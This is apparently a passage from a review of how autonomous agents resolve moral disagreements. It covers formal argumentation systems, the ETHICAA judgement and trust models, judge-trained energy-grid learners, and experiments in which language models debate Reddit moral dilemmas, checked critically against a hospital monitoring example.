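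The paper distinguishes this kind of explanation from a formal proof, which may satisfy a regulator without helping an ordinary user. It is unclear whether a sick or angry patient would follow the explanation. The evidence for all these systems consists of definitions, proofs and worked examples, not trials with the people the decisions would affect. The short version of *The Jiminy Advisor* acknowledges that, beyond the obvious engineering difficulties, it was still hard to evaluate the shortcomings of any method for resolving moral conflicts.

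A traceable decision requires people to write the norms first. The Jiminy system classifies a situation as morally sensitive only if it matches one of these norms. If a visitor mentions their own illness within range of the patient's monitor and no norm covers visitors, the monitor handles the recording as routine data. A harmless situation would produce the same result, so nothing in the output shows that a moral question was missed.

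People also have to write down which conclusions conflict. In the smart-speaker example, protecting privacy counts as an attack on reporting a threat, but not the other way around, so the user's own duty to report fails when the program considers the user's norms alone. If each attacked the other, the user would have faced a dilemma instead. A stakeholder who checked only the norms could easily miss this, because the list of conflicts is part of the vocabulary that all the stakeholders share.

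Ozaki and colleagues do not claim to solve the general problem. The possible exceptions are unlimited, and people tend to notice one only when they meet it. Bringsjord and colleagues face the same objection about the knowledge their adjudicator needs. They plan to connect it to existing databases of facts and suggest that automated reasoning might generate new knowledge from what an agent perceives. Databases could help an adjudicator identify a car engine, but they are less likely to contain the terms on which a particular patient agreed to share medical information.

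Language models that debate in free text avoid much of this preparation, since they can argue about a visitor's privacy without being given a norm for it. But if a hospital found their verdict mistaken, it would have no list of norms to correct. With a formal system, the hospital can trace a wrongful warning to the norm or ranking responsible, ask whoever supplied it for a better one, and rerun the case to see whether the decision changes.

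## Simulations of agents that judge one another

Formal argument systems work through one dispute at a time. In a simulation, researchers place software agents in an artificial market or power grid and record what they do over many steps. This lets researchers see how a procedure works when agents meet repeatedly, remember earlier conduct or receive new rules. In several of these simulations, the agents judge each other's behaviour without seeking a joint decision. Judging is useful even if a disagreement is never resolved, because an agent that has to delegate a task needs to know which others it can rely on.

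### The good and the right

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed the model behind much of this work as part of the ETHICAA project. Each agent has two separate bodies of ethical knowledge. The theory of the good contains values, such as generosity, with a description of the actions that promote them, and moral rules that rate actions or values as good or bad in a given situation. The theory of the right contains ethical principles, ranked by preference, for reconciling morality with what the agent wants and is able to do. Because the two are separate, an agent can judge a starving orphan's theft of an apple to be bad under the theory of the good but still acceptable under the theory of the right.

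An agent reaches a judgement in four steps:

1. It forms beliefs about the situation and updates its desires.
2. It works out which actions it can carry out, and which would satisfy a desire.
3. It applies its values and moral rules to find out which actions are moral.
4. It tests each action against each ethical principle and selects the actions that satisfy the highest-ranked principle, with lower-ranked principles breaking ties.

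In their demonstration, an agent named Robin Hood can give, steal, court or wait. It believes that Paul is poor and that Prince John and Peter are rich. It desires to court Marian and to steal from the rich, and its moral rules favour giving to the poor. The top principle requires an action that is both moral and desired, and none is available. The second permits a moral action that the agent has no desire to avoid, and the third permits a desired action that is not immoral. The agent therefore gives money to Paul. If the second and third principles were swapped, it would court Marian or rob Prince John or Peter.

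The program's ethics come entirely from its inputs. In another example, a killer asks a householder where his victim is hiding, and the householder can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Refusing satisfies all three of the householder's principles, so the householder refuses however they are ranked. Cointe and colleagues also list telling the truth as compatible with the doctrine of double effect. That is debatable, since the answer would help the killer, but they give no argument for it, and the program would run equally well if they had listed it as incompatible.

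### Whose ethics the judge applies

An agent can apply the same four steps to another agent's action. In what Cointe and colleagues call a blind judgement, it knows only what the other agent did and relies on its own beliefs, rules and principles for everything else. In their example, an agent named Little John gives money to Peter, and an agent named Robin Hood judges the gift unethical because it believes Peter is rich. When the researchers replaced Robin Hood's beliefs with Little John's, according to which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, Robin Hood judged the gift ethical, so the two agents had disagreed about who was poor rather than about whether to help the poor.

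In a partly informed judgement, the judge uses one part of the other agent's outlook, which may be its beliefs, its theory of the good or its theory of the right. People do something similar when they judge a physician by the medical code instead of their own rules. In a fully informed judgement, the judge uses the other agent's whole outlook to check whether that agent followed its own ethics. This tests only consistency, so an agent whose rules favoured cruelty would pass by being cruel. Cointe and colleagues accept that every verdict is relative to the beliefs and theories used to reach it.

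Borrowing one part at a time could help to diagnose a dispute. In the monitoring case, the compliance agent could judge the other two agents' opposition to a warning in three ways:

| Agent that opposes a warning | By the compliance agent's own beliefs and rules | With the other agent's beliefs | With the other agent's moral rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's agent | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong |
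| Patient's agent | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |

The table shows that the dispute with the hospital's agent comes from differing beliefs and the dispute with the patient's agent comes from differing moral rules, but it does not resolve either dispute.

To make these substitutions, the judge must know what the other agent believes and which rules it follows. Cointe and colleagues leave open how it would find out. An agent with something to gain could publish better rules than it follows. Agents that run on language models have no separate list of moral rules to hand over. They can describe their values when asked, but the description may not match how they act. The demonstration shows that the method runs on agents with explicit rules, but not whether it would work on others.

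### Environmental values on a stock market

In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* (2016), Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier applied the model to a simulated stock market. For each stock, ten agents placed random orders to create activity. Eight more agents followed a simple profit-seeking strategy. Two ethical agents used the same strategy to decide which trades were desirable, but also applied environmental values. Every agent started with a random portfolio worth about €500.

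The ethical agents rated each stock by the company's activities and certificates. They approved of trading in Legrand, a French maker of electrical equipment, because it held an FSC label, a certificate for responsible forestry. For EDF, the French national energy producer, nuclear power counted in its favour under the value of fighting climate change and against it under the value of promoting renewable energy. All three of the agents' ethical principles excluded any action that was immoral in some respect, so the one objection was enough to rule out trading in EDF.

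The researchers tracked the contents of the portfolios and published one they considered representative. The number of EDF shares in it never changed. The agent holding it traded Legrand most, and traded other stocks when no moral trade was possible. The EDF result was predictable from the rules, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program applies its rules consistently in a busy market.

The rules classed both buying and selling EDF shares as wrong, so an agent that started with nuclear shares had to keep them. An investor who objected to nuclear power would probably have wanted the agent to sell. Cointe and colleagues did not measure how much profit the ethical agents gave up by following the rules. These agents judged only their own trades.

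### From judgements to trust

The project's final report, *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018), extended the model to other agents' conduct over time. The judge reviews each action it has observed and records whether it would have counted as right. It then computes an "image" of the other agent:

image = total weight of the approved actions / total weight of all the observed actions

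In the project's program, every action has the same weight. An image below 0.4 counts as improper, from 0.4 up to 0.6 as neutral, and above that as congruent. The judge trusts an agent whose image reaches a chosen threshold. It can keep separate images for separate sets of rules, so it can trust an agent's honesty without trusting its environmental record. The judge's own moral rules can then take trust into account, for example by treating it as irresponsible to delegate a task to an agent with a bad image. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* presents the same approach.

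Boissier and colleagues suggest that the settings can express values. A tolerant judge keeps its threshold low until it has seen enough actions to judge fairly, and a forgiving judge gives recent actions more weight. Suppose a judge disapproves of an agent's first three actions and approves of the next three. With equal weights, the image is 0.5, which is neutral. With weights rising from 1 to 6, it is 15/21, or 0.71, which is congruent. But the same weights discount past merit. If the three approved actions came first, the image would be 6/21, or 0.29, and the agent would count as improper despite having the same number of approved actions.

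The team tested the model in another simulated stock market, with three groups of ethical agents that each held a different theory of the good, plus agents that traded at random. One ethical agent judged the rest. Agents with the same ethics as the judge kept similar images throughout, and most of the others moved slowly towards a value that reflected their behaviour. Some of the random traders, however, stayed at exactly 0 because they dealt only in stocks that the judge considered bad, or at exactly 1 because they dealt only in stocks that it considered good. An agent with no ethics could therefore earn a perfect image because of the stock its programmers had assigned to it. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the model evaluates conduct without considering intentions.

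The published results show how the images changed, but not whether agents that relied on them cooperated more or avoided bad partners. Trust of this kind may also not reduce disagreement, because agents would tend to trust those who already share their ethics. The image is high when the other agent acts as the judge would have. Boissier and colleagues imagine something similar in their Robin Hood world, where Robin Hood and Little John set up an organisation to steal from the rich, and the Sheriff of Nottingham recruits agents who believe stealing is immoral.

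Separation may work in a market, where an agent can usually find another trading partner, but the three monitoring agents have to deal with one another because they share a patient. If the patient's agent keeps opposing warnings, its image in the compliance agent's records will fall, even though its designers may have intended it to oppose them. If a hospital weighted votes by these images, the patient's agent would gradually lose its influence for doing its job as the patient's advocate.

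### Judges that train other agents

Judgements can also serve as training signals. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated neighbourhood power grid in which a learning agent manages each building's energy. Through reinforcement learning, the learners try out actions and gradually favour those that earn higher rewards. At each step, a learner decides how much energy to consume from the grid or its battery, and how much to store, give away, buy or sell. The simulation keeps energy scarce at most steps so that almost any choice goes against some value.

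The rewards come from four judging agents, a simplified version of the ETHICAA design. Each applies symbolic rules for one value:

| Judge | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Security of supply | Improving the building's own comfort is moral |
| Affordability | Spending too much for the user's budget is immoral |
| Inclusiveness | Making comfort more equal between buildings is moral |
| Environmental sustainability | Limiting exchanges with the national grid is moral |

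A later article in French, *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2023), describes the same approach in detail. Each judge rates the six parts of an action separately as moral, immoral or neutral. The reward from each judge is the share of its non-neutral ratings that are moral, or 0.5 if every rating is neutral. The learner receives the average of the four judges' rewards.

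Averaging the judges' ratings settles every conflict between them, but it lets approval from some cancel condemnation from another. If three judges give 1 and the fourth gives 0, the learner receives 0.75, the same as if all four had given 0.75. The ratings can also be crude. Under one sustainability rule, giving away any amount of energy counts as supporting that value, so a small gift rates as highly as a large one.

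For the 2023 article, the researchers simulated one grid with 26 learners (20 households, five offices and a school) and one with 100. In some runs, either all four judges or only one was active throughout. In others, the researchers switched the judges on one at a time, or started with all four and switched them off one at a time, to see how learners coped with changing rules. They ran each set-up 20 times, for 10,000 steps each time, and measured the rewards.

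With all four judges active, the average reward rose during the simulation, although Chaput and colleagues say the increase could have been larger. It then dropped towards the end, mostly because of the inclusiveness judge, which had the most rules. The researchers could not tell whether those rules or the learning algorithm caused the drop. When the judges were added one at a time, the learners still learned the sustainability rules and did slightly better on inclusiveness than when all four judges were present from the start. Scores were similar on the small and larger grids. The learners also adapted when the researchers removed judges, so a designer could revise the rules without retraining every learner from the beginning.

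These results show that the learners adapt, but the score comes from the judges themselves, so a high reward means that a learner satisfies the rules as written, including the rule about token gifts. Nobody asked residents whether they found the distribution of energy fair, and the method does not guarantee moral compliance, according to the 2021 presentation of the work. Because the judges look only at what a learner perceives and does, and not at its reasons, the method could in principle apply to learners without explicit rules, which is an advantage over fully informed judgement. However, the judges need a good deal of data about each building, which reduces privacy.

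Chaput and colleagues also note that a plain average cannot change priorities with the circumstances. When a hospital is running out of power, buying from the national grid should matter more than sustainability, but on another day the priority might reverse. They suggest letting the judges argue, or adding another judge to decide between them. *AJAR* (Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues, 2023) took up the first idea by deriving rewards from argumentation.

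In the monitoring case, averaging the judges' scores would amount to holding a vote in advance. Suppose a monitor were trained by three judges with the same verdicts as the agents, each giving 1 for an action it approved of and 0 for one it did not. Warning the patient would earn an average of 1/3 and not warning would earn 2/3, so, other things being equal, the monitor would learn not to warn. The patient would then deal with a single monitor, whose behaviour would not show which judge had objected to what.

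### Negotiated codes and labelled actions

In all these simulations, people write the moral rules. In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (2019), Nallur and Collier propose letting agents work out their own rules. They argue that designers cannot foresee every encounter between machines from different makers, and that human morality also grew out of repeated dealings. They draw on David Hume, who traced moral judgement to feelings of approval and disapproval, and on Gauthier's theory of morality as a rational bargain.

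Their agents would play a tournament of different games. It might start with 100 rounds of the Minority Game, in which players win by making the less popular choice, and continue with 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The agents would predict the consequences of their moves, recognise one another from game to game, and propose rules of conduct that others could accept or reject. Successful agents would survive and reproduce. A code that a majority still held at the end would count as the ethics of the agents' society.

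Nallur and Collier describe work in progress and report no results, so there is no evidence yet that such codes would emerge. Their design also assumes part of what it would need to show, because an agent never breaks a code it has accepted. An agent's negotiating strength affects the outcome, so the code may simply favour the strong. Nallur and Collier acknowledge that agents could settle on a stable code that people would find unacceptable. Monitoring agents, for example, might well agree never to warn anybody if warnings caused trouble for all of them, since the patient who would suffer is not a player. Nallur and Collier suggest excluding certain rules from the start, but this again relies on the designer's ethics.

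Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has worked with computer scientists on a different source of rules, the classification institution. Like a court, it announces which actions are acceptable, and the members of the group do much of the enforcing. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) builds the classification into a simulated world where agents forage for berries. One kind of berry is poisonous, but its delayed effects make it hard for agents to learn to avoid it. They learned better when eating it was taboo and other agents could punish offenders. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the agents' overall returns further because it gave them more practice in enforcing rules.

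The agents learned to obey and enforce a rule about a harmless berry, though the rule had no merit of its own. A researcher who measured only compliance could not have told it apart from the rule about poison, so compliance alone does not show that a rule has merit.

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues, 2024) considers the case in which several institutions claim authority. Its agents run on language models, and an added component lets them learn from their peers' behaviour which institution the group follows. Agents with this component cooperated more stably than agents without it. A newly installed monitoring agent could use the same method to discover that the others defer to the duty nurse and ignore the manufacturer's helpdesk. The method would not show whether the patient had agreed to the nurse's authority.

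## Experiments in which language models debate moral cases

Agents that run on language models can argue about a moral case in ordinary sentences, without the written rules that formal systems and simulated judges need. In a typical experiment, a program sends one case to two or more models and asks each for a verdict and an explanation. It then shows each model the others' answers and asks again, repeating this step until the verdicts match or a set number of rounds has passed. Researchers can count how often the models change their verdicts, but it is harder to tell whether the changes are improvements, because most of the cases have no agreed answer.

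### Which model changes its verdict

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran more than 30,000 debates about moral cases between language models. Half were among OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models that reason before they answer have superseded all three, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that their findings may not apply to these newer models.

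The cases came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Out of 3,272 posts from early 2025, the researchers chose the 1,000 that had divided commenters most. The models could blame the narrator, the other side, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The researchers instructed them to prioritize finding the correct verdict and not to change a verdict merely to reach agreement. Each debate lasted at most four rounds.

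In the simultaneous version, two models gave their first verdicts without seeing each other's answers. GPT sided with the narrator in 78.8 per cent of its debates with Claude and 84.9 per cent of its debates with Gemini. Claude did so in about 55 per cent of cases and Gemini in about 51 per cent. Gemini blamed the narrator alone in about a third of cases, while GPT did so in only about 4 per cent. GPT's two figures differ by six points, although it had not yet seen either partner's answers.

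| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed in rounds 2–4 | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

The first three figures in the last row add up to 103 per cent, so at least one is wrong. If the other two are right, Claude and Gemini agreed immediately on 50.0 per cent of the cases.

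The revision rates in the table are shares of all 1,000 cases, including those where the models agreed from the start. When Claude and GPT initially disagreed, Claude changed its verdict 83 per cent of the time and GPT 9 per cent. In the 464 cases where GPT and Gemini initially disagreed, GPT changed its verdict in six and Gemini in 412. Because GPT changed its verdict so rarely, at least 284 of the 290 agreements it reached with Gemini after the first round were on GPT's original verdict. For GPT and Claude, the figure is at least 214 out of 245.

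These debates mostly ended with the models adopting GPT's verdict. GPT may have had better arguments, or it may have repeated its verdict until its partners gave up theirs. The same models behaved very differently when they spoke in turn, which makes it less likely that GPT's arguments were better.

### Speaking in turn

In the turn-by-turn version, the second model reads the first model's verdict before giving its own. When Claude spoke first and GPT second, nearly 90 per cent of debates ended in the first round, so GPT usually agreed with Claude immediately. When GPT spoke first, only about 40 per cent ended in the first round. The two models agreed on 66 per cent of cases when neither could see the other's answer, so reading GPT's verdict may have made Claude more likely to disagree. Gemini agreed with whichever model spoke before it about 90 per cent of the time.

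Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate inertia, a language model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, from conformity, its tendency to choose a verdict that other models have already given. The table shows how much each factor multiplies the odds that a language model picks a given verdict, so a value of 1 means no effect.

| Model | It gave this verdict last round | Another model gave it earlier in the same round | Another model gave it in a previous round |
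|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 8.31 | 9.20 | 1.30 |
| Claude | 4.39 | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| Gemini | 2.76 | 5.21 | 0.99 |

GPT has the highest values for both inertia and within-round conformity. In the first round it has no earlier verdict of its own to repeat, so it tends to follow the first speaker if it goes second. Once it has answered, it tends to keep its answer. Whether GPT looked stubborn or compliant therefore depended largely on when the program prompted it. Claude's estimated within-round conformity is close to 1, which does not explain why it disagreed so often when GPT went first.

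When all three models took turns, they agreed on nearly every case. The group sided with the narrator in more than 70 per cent of cases when GPT spoke first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A hospital that set the speaking order for its monitoring agents would thus have the same kind of power as one that set the order of a knockout vote. It could reduce that power by collecting all the verdicts before any agent sees another's, although the agents least likely to change their verdicts would still have an advantage in later rounds.

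When Sachdeva and van Nuenen instructed the models to give agreement the same weight as correctness, all the models revised more often, but GPT remained the least likely to. Their figures show that consensus rose for two of the three pairs, although they write that it did not rise. The share of debates without agreement fell from 9.4 to 6.2 per cent for Claude and GPT and from 17.4 to 7.3 per cent for GPT and Gemini, and it rose from 11.5 to 12.9 per cent for Claude and Gemini. When they instructed the models to prioritise convincing their opponent, the share without agreement rose for every pair, to between 15 and 24 per cent.

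The results for open models, which anyone can download and run, show that not all language models share these tendencies. DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT, but its odds of choosing a verdict halved if another model had just given that verdict. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest revision rate, 45 per cent, but still failed to agree with its partner in 28 to 31 per cent of debates. It often switched to a verdict that didn't match the other model's, so a high revision rate does not mean that a model is responding to arguments.

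### How stable one model's verdict is

A model might change some verdicts even without a debate, because it can give different answers to the same question. Sachdeva and van Nuenen checked this by giving each model all 1,000 cases three more times, alone and without the debate instructions. GPT's verdicts matched its first-round debate verdicts 85 to 87 per cent of the time, and Claude's matched 71 to 78 per cent.

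Gemini's solo verdicts matched its first-round debate verdicts only 53 to 54 per cent of the time, about as often as its first-round verdicts matched GPT's. It sided with the narrator in about 27 per cent of cases alone and 51 per cent in the first round of a debate. It blamed everyone in about a quarter of cases alone and about 7 per cent in the first round. The debate instructions had therefore changed many of Gemini's verdicts before it read any argument. Comparing only its solo and final answers would have led researchers to attribute to the discussion changes that the instructions caused.

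The same two researchers studied solo verdicts on a larger scale in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), using 2,939 posts from the same forum and the same three months. Another model rewrote each post in 11 ways that kept the underlying conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that the conflict was intact in all of them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts.

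Small edits, such as a change in the weather or an extra irrelevant sentence, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 per cent by which the models disagreed with themselves on the unedited posts. Changing the point of view to the first or third person altered 24.3 per cent. The narrator's voice may not account for the whole effect, because these versions also presented the story as a general ethical dilemma, removed the forum's jargon and changed the instructions to match.

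The way the researchers asked for a verdict affected the verdict more than any of the rewriting did. On a sample of 1,200 posts, they asked for the verdict before the explanation, asked for the explanation first, or moved the instructions to a different part of the input. They also gave the model the post with no instructions. Any two of the structured methods produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time.

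Some added sentences pushed verdicts in a particular direction. The models were more likely to blame the narrator when told that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. Adding a claim by the narrator to have done nothing wrong often had the same effect. Turn-by-turn debate also gives a model information about others' judgments when it shows what another model has decided.

If the patient's agent wrote the case summary for the other monitoring agents, its choice of narrator could change their verdicts even if every statement were true. The hospital could instead give every agent the same neutral account, or several accounts told from different sides. A verdict that changed between accounts would be a weak basis for breaking confidentiality.

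Claude revises its answers in disputed cases far more often than its ordinary inconsistency would explain, so the other model's answer clearly has an effect. But the experiments do not separate the effect of the reasons in that answer from the effect of the verdict. Researchers could separate them by showing some models only the verdict and others the verdict with its explanation.

### Merging the objections into one proposal

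In the Reddit debates, models chose among fixed verdicts. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) also let agents propose their own actions, which a moderator then combined. The title refers to instructions for a model to describe the person who must decide, list everyone affected, follow the consequences at least two steps ahead, state what is uncertain, and only then commit to an action.

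Each debate had three agents, which spoke for the person making the formal decision, the person most affected and a third party. The agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano or gpt-4o, and the smaller gpt-4o-mini acted as moderator. The researchers wrote five scenarios to provoke conflict, including one about a whistleblower at a drug company and one about an engineer of self-driving cars. With two models and ten repetitions, this gave 100 planned debates. They tried four designs in turn:

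| Design | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| Agents debate and choose from a closed list of actions | 6% |
| Agents may also propose new actions | 9% |
| Moderator writes a compromise; agents accept, accept with changes or reject | 0% |
| Moderator merges the requested changes into one proposal; agents accept or reject | 78 of 82 debates (95%) |

When agents could propose new actions, they did so in 73 per cent of their final answers, and the moderator found a coherent compromise in 82 debates. In the third design, no agent rejected these compromises, but each asked for a different change. The moderator then wrote a second proposal that addressed an average of 2.98 of the three requested changes, and the agents accepted it in 242 of 246 votes.

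Part of this result looks like real agreement. The final proposal answered nearly all the objections, and the four votes against it came from agents whose interests it damaged. In the self-driving car scenario, for example, an agent that represented future pedestrians voted against it.

But in the last step, the moderator merged the objections and the agents also lost the option of accepting with changes. Since nobody had rejected the first compromise, most of the agents might have accepted it too if they could only answer yes or no. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed an accept-or-reject vote on the first compromise, or a vote with all three answers on the merged proposal.

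The first and last figures also measure different things. In the first design, consensus meant that three agents independently named the same action, and in the last it meant that nobody objected to one proposal. If three agents each chose at random from five actions, they would all name the same one in 4 per cent of debates on average. If they each accepted or rejected a single proposal at random with equal probability, they would all accept it in 12.5 per cent. Changing the question would therefore raise the consensus rate, although chance alone would not bring it near 95 per cent.

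The 95 per cent also excludes the 18 debates in which the moderator found no compromise, so the procedure reached full consensus in 78 of the 100 planned debates. In a second test on 30 everyday dilemmas with two models, 22 of the 60 debates reached agreement before the final stage and 35 of the remaining 38 ended in a unanimous vote. Cooper and Velásquez report this as complete convergence with no rejected proposals, but their numbers add up to agreement in 57 of the 60 debates.

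In a later comparison on 30 new cases, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as moderator, agents agreed much less often. They reached full consensus in 52 per cent of debates when they followed the narrative instructions and in 63 per cent when they were told only to think step by step. The new moderator is probably not the main reason for the drop, because 44 of the 50 debates it moderated on the original five scenarios ended in full consensus. The narrative instructions are therefore not needed for high agreement, and the rate of agreement depends heavily on the cases or on the models that run the agents.

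The rule for counting votes also matters. The four votes against the merged proposals fell in four different debates, so a majority rule would have passed all 82 proposals. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) for the finding that a debate's outcome can depend substantially on whether agents vote or seek consensus. Cooper and Velásquez suggest sending remaining rejections to a human, which is a better use of them than outvoting them.

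In the monitoring case, a moderator might propose asking the patient once more and calling a nurse from outside the treatment team if no clear answer comes within five minutes. All three agents could accept this for good reasons. They might also accept a vaguer plan to "respect the patient's wishes while ensuring safety", which would leave the monitor without an instruction. The experiment measured whether a proposal addressed the agents' objections, not whether anyone could carry it out. Cooper and Velásquez caution that agreement among agents is not consent from the people those agents represent.

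### Facts that disappear during discussion

Wan and colleagues studied what happens to evidence while models talk. They used 710 moral cases, also from "Am I the Asshole", on which human judges had disagreed, and 1,044 news stories on disputed issues. OpenAI's GPT-5 split each case into at most 15 short facts and marked those that could change how someone judged it. The researchers then gave each agent only some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. All the agents in a group ran on the same model.

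The agents discussed each case for three rounds and were told to keep the facts they knew where possible. For moral cases in which all agents read each other's answers, the table shows the share of important facts that still appeared in at least one agent's answer.

| Model | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 79.0% | 60.1% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 92.9% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
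| Qwen 3.5 | 100% | 95.2% | 85.2% | 78.3% |

GPT-4.1 agents lost up to almost 65 per cent of the important facts in the moral cases when each could read only some of the others' answers. The highest loss overall was 72.7 per cent, on news stories. Discussion caused much of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their answers to the news stories three times without seeing one another's, they lost 19.2 per cent of the important facts, compared with 67.8 per cent when they all read one another's answers.

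The format probably contributed too, because each agent had to express its view in one paragraph. Some shortening is harmless, so Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the remaining facts would give a misleading picture of the case. For the moral cases, GPT-5 judged the picture misleading 31.0 per cent of the time after the first round and 64.5 per cent after the third. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on one model's judgement, and human annotators matched GPT-5's labels of which facts were important only about 77 per cent of the time.

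As they lost facts, GPT-4.1 agents also moved towards the same position. For all three models, the group's majority tended to match the answer the model gave when asked directly. On the moral cases, the two matched 66 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the model and on which agents could read whose answers, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The agents had started from assigned positions, and the discussion seems to have moved them partly back to the model's usual answer.

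In another test, the researchers chose less controversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After a discussion, the group reached the wrong verdict in 19.2 per cent of them. Discussion could not improve the score, because the model had been right every time. The test therefore shows that discussion can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Finding out whether it does more harm than good overall would require adding the cases the single model got wrong and counting how many the group corrected.

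Simple remedies had limited success. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but preserved few additional facts. A mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8 per cent of the important facts in the news stories, compared with 35.7 per cent for a group of three OpenAI models. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of models. However, when every agent read every other agent's output, single-model groups of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 32.2, 64.8 and 71.5 per cent respectively, an average of 56.2 per cent. Most of the mixed group's advantage may therefore come from including two models that retain more facts.

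The researchers also gave one agent false information about a news story. The falsehood appeared in 58.9 per cent of the groups' final answers, although GPT-4.1 had recognised every such falsehood when it could read the whole story. Wan and colleagues report that this agent's presence cut the share of important facts that survived from 46.5 to 19.3 per cent. But 46.5 per cent matches their result for moral cases, and their table gives 32.2 per cent for news stories, so the fall was smaller than they state.

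An adjudicator that reads the full record of the discussion, not only the closing statements, may be able to recover a fact missing from the final answers. Wan and colleagues propose a shared list of evidence that the agents cannot shorten as they talk. For the monitor, the list might include the time of the blood-sugar reading, the exact words of the patient's refusal and any consent form the patient had signed. A summary such as "the patient values privacy but may be at risk" is accurate but leaves out what the nurse would need to decide.

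### Agreement on verdicts and on reasons

Models may agree because they have considered different reasons and reached the same conclusion, or because they think alike from the start. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons that models and people give for moral judgements. The models in this study answered separately, without debating.

One study used 500 short cases from an existing test of moral judgement. Three people from a group of five with broadly Central European backgrounds judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models judged the same cases. For some kinds of case, the people and models also picked which of ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and telling the truth, supported the verdict.

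The three leading models agreed with the majority of the human judges in 88.3 to 88.9 per cent of cases. To compare two judges' reasons, the researchers divided the number of principles both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen, so 1 means identical choices and 0 means no principles in common.

| Kind of case | People with one another | Leading models with one another | People with models |
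|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday right and wrong | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |

The three leading models, each trained by a different company, chose more similar reasons than three people did. This similarity is larger and clearer than the models' difference from people, since people also differed a good deal from one another. A majority of such models provides less extra evidence than three separate votes suggest, because the jury theorem assumes independent judgement.

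In one example, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model called it morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent of their choices), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0 per cent of the time. The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less than people did.

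That last difference could affect the monitor. A patient who shared information in confidence may object mainly that the hospital broke its promise. If all the agents ran on similar models, they might discuss harm and respect at length but give the promise little weight, and probably none of them would point this out.

Machidon and colleagues found that their leading models agreed with one another on about 91 per cent of cases. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's Reddit debates, the paired models' first verdicts matched in only half to two-thirds of cases. The Reddit cases had divided human readers, and the models had five verdicts to choose from. Similar models can evidently still disagree on hard cases.

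Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tracked the models' reasons during debate. They had another model identify up to five values in each explanation, from a list of 48, and measured the overlap between the debating models' values in the same way as Machidon and colleagues. The overlap averaged 0.25 to 0.30 when two models disagreed on the verdict and 0.40 to 0.48 when they agreed. The overlap rose by 30 to 60 per cent in debates that moved from disagreement to consensus. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's emphasis on personal liberty after changing their verdicts.

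This could mean that GPT's reasons persuaded them, or that a model which switches to a new verdict then produces the usual reasons for it. Explanations written after the change are not enough to tell which. The 48 values also do not correspond to ethical theories, so the debates do not show whether groups of models judge more by consequences than single models do.

### What debate adds to a single answer

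None of these experiments shows that debate gives better moral verdicts than asking one model once. The Reddit cases have no accepted answers, and the test with accepted answers included only cases the single model had already got right. A fair test would also give the single model as much computing time as the group, since a debate queries several models over several rounds.

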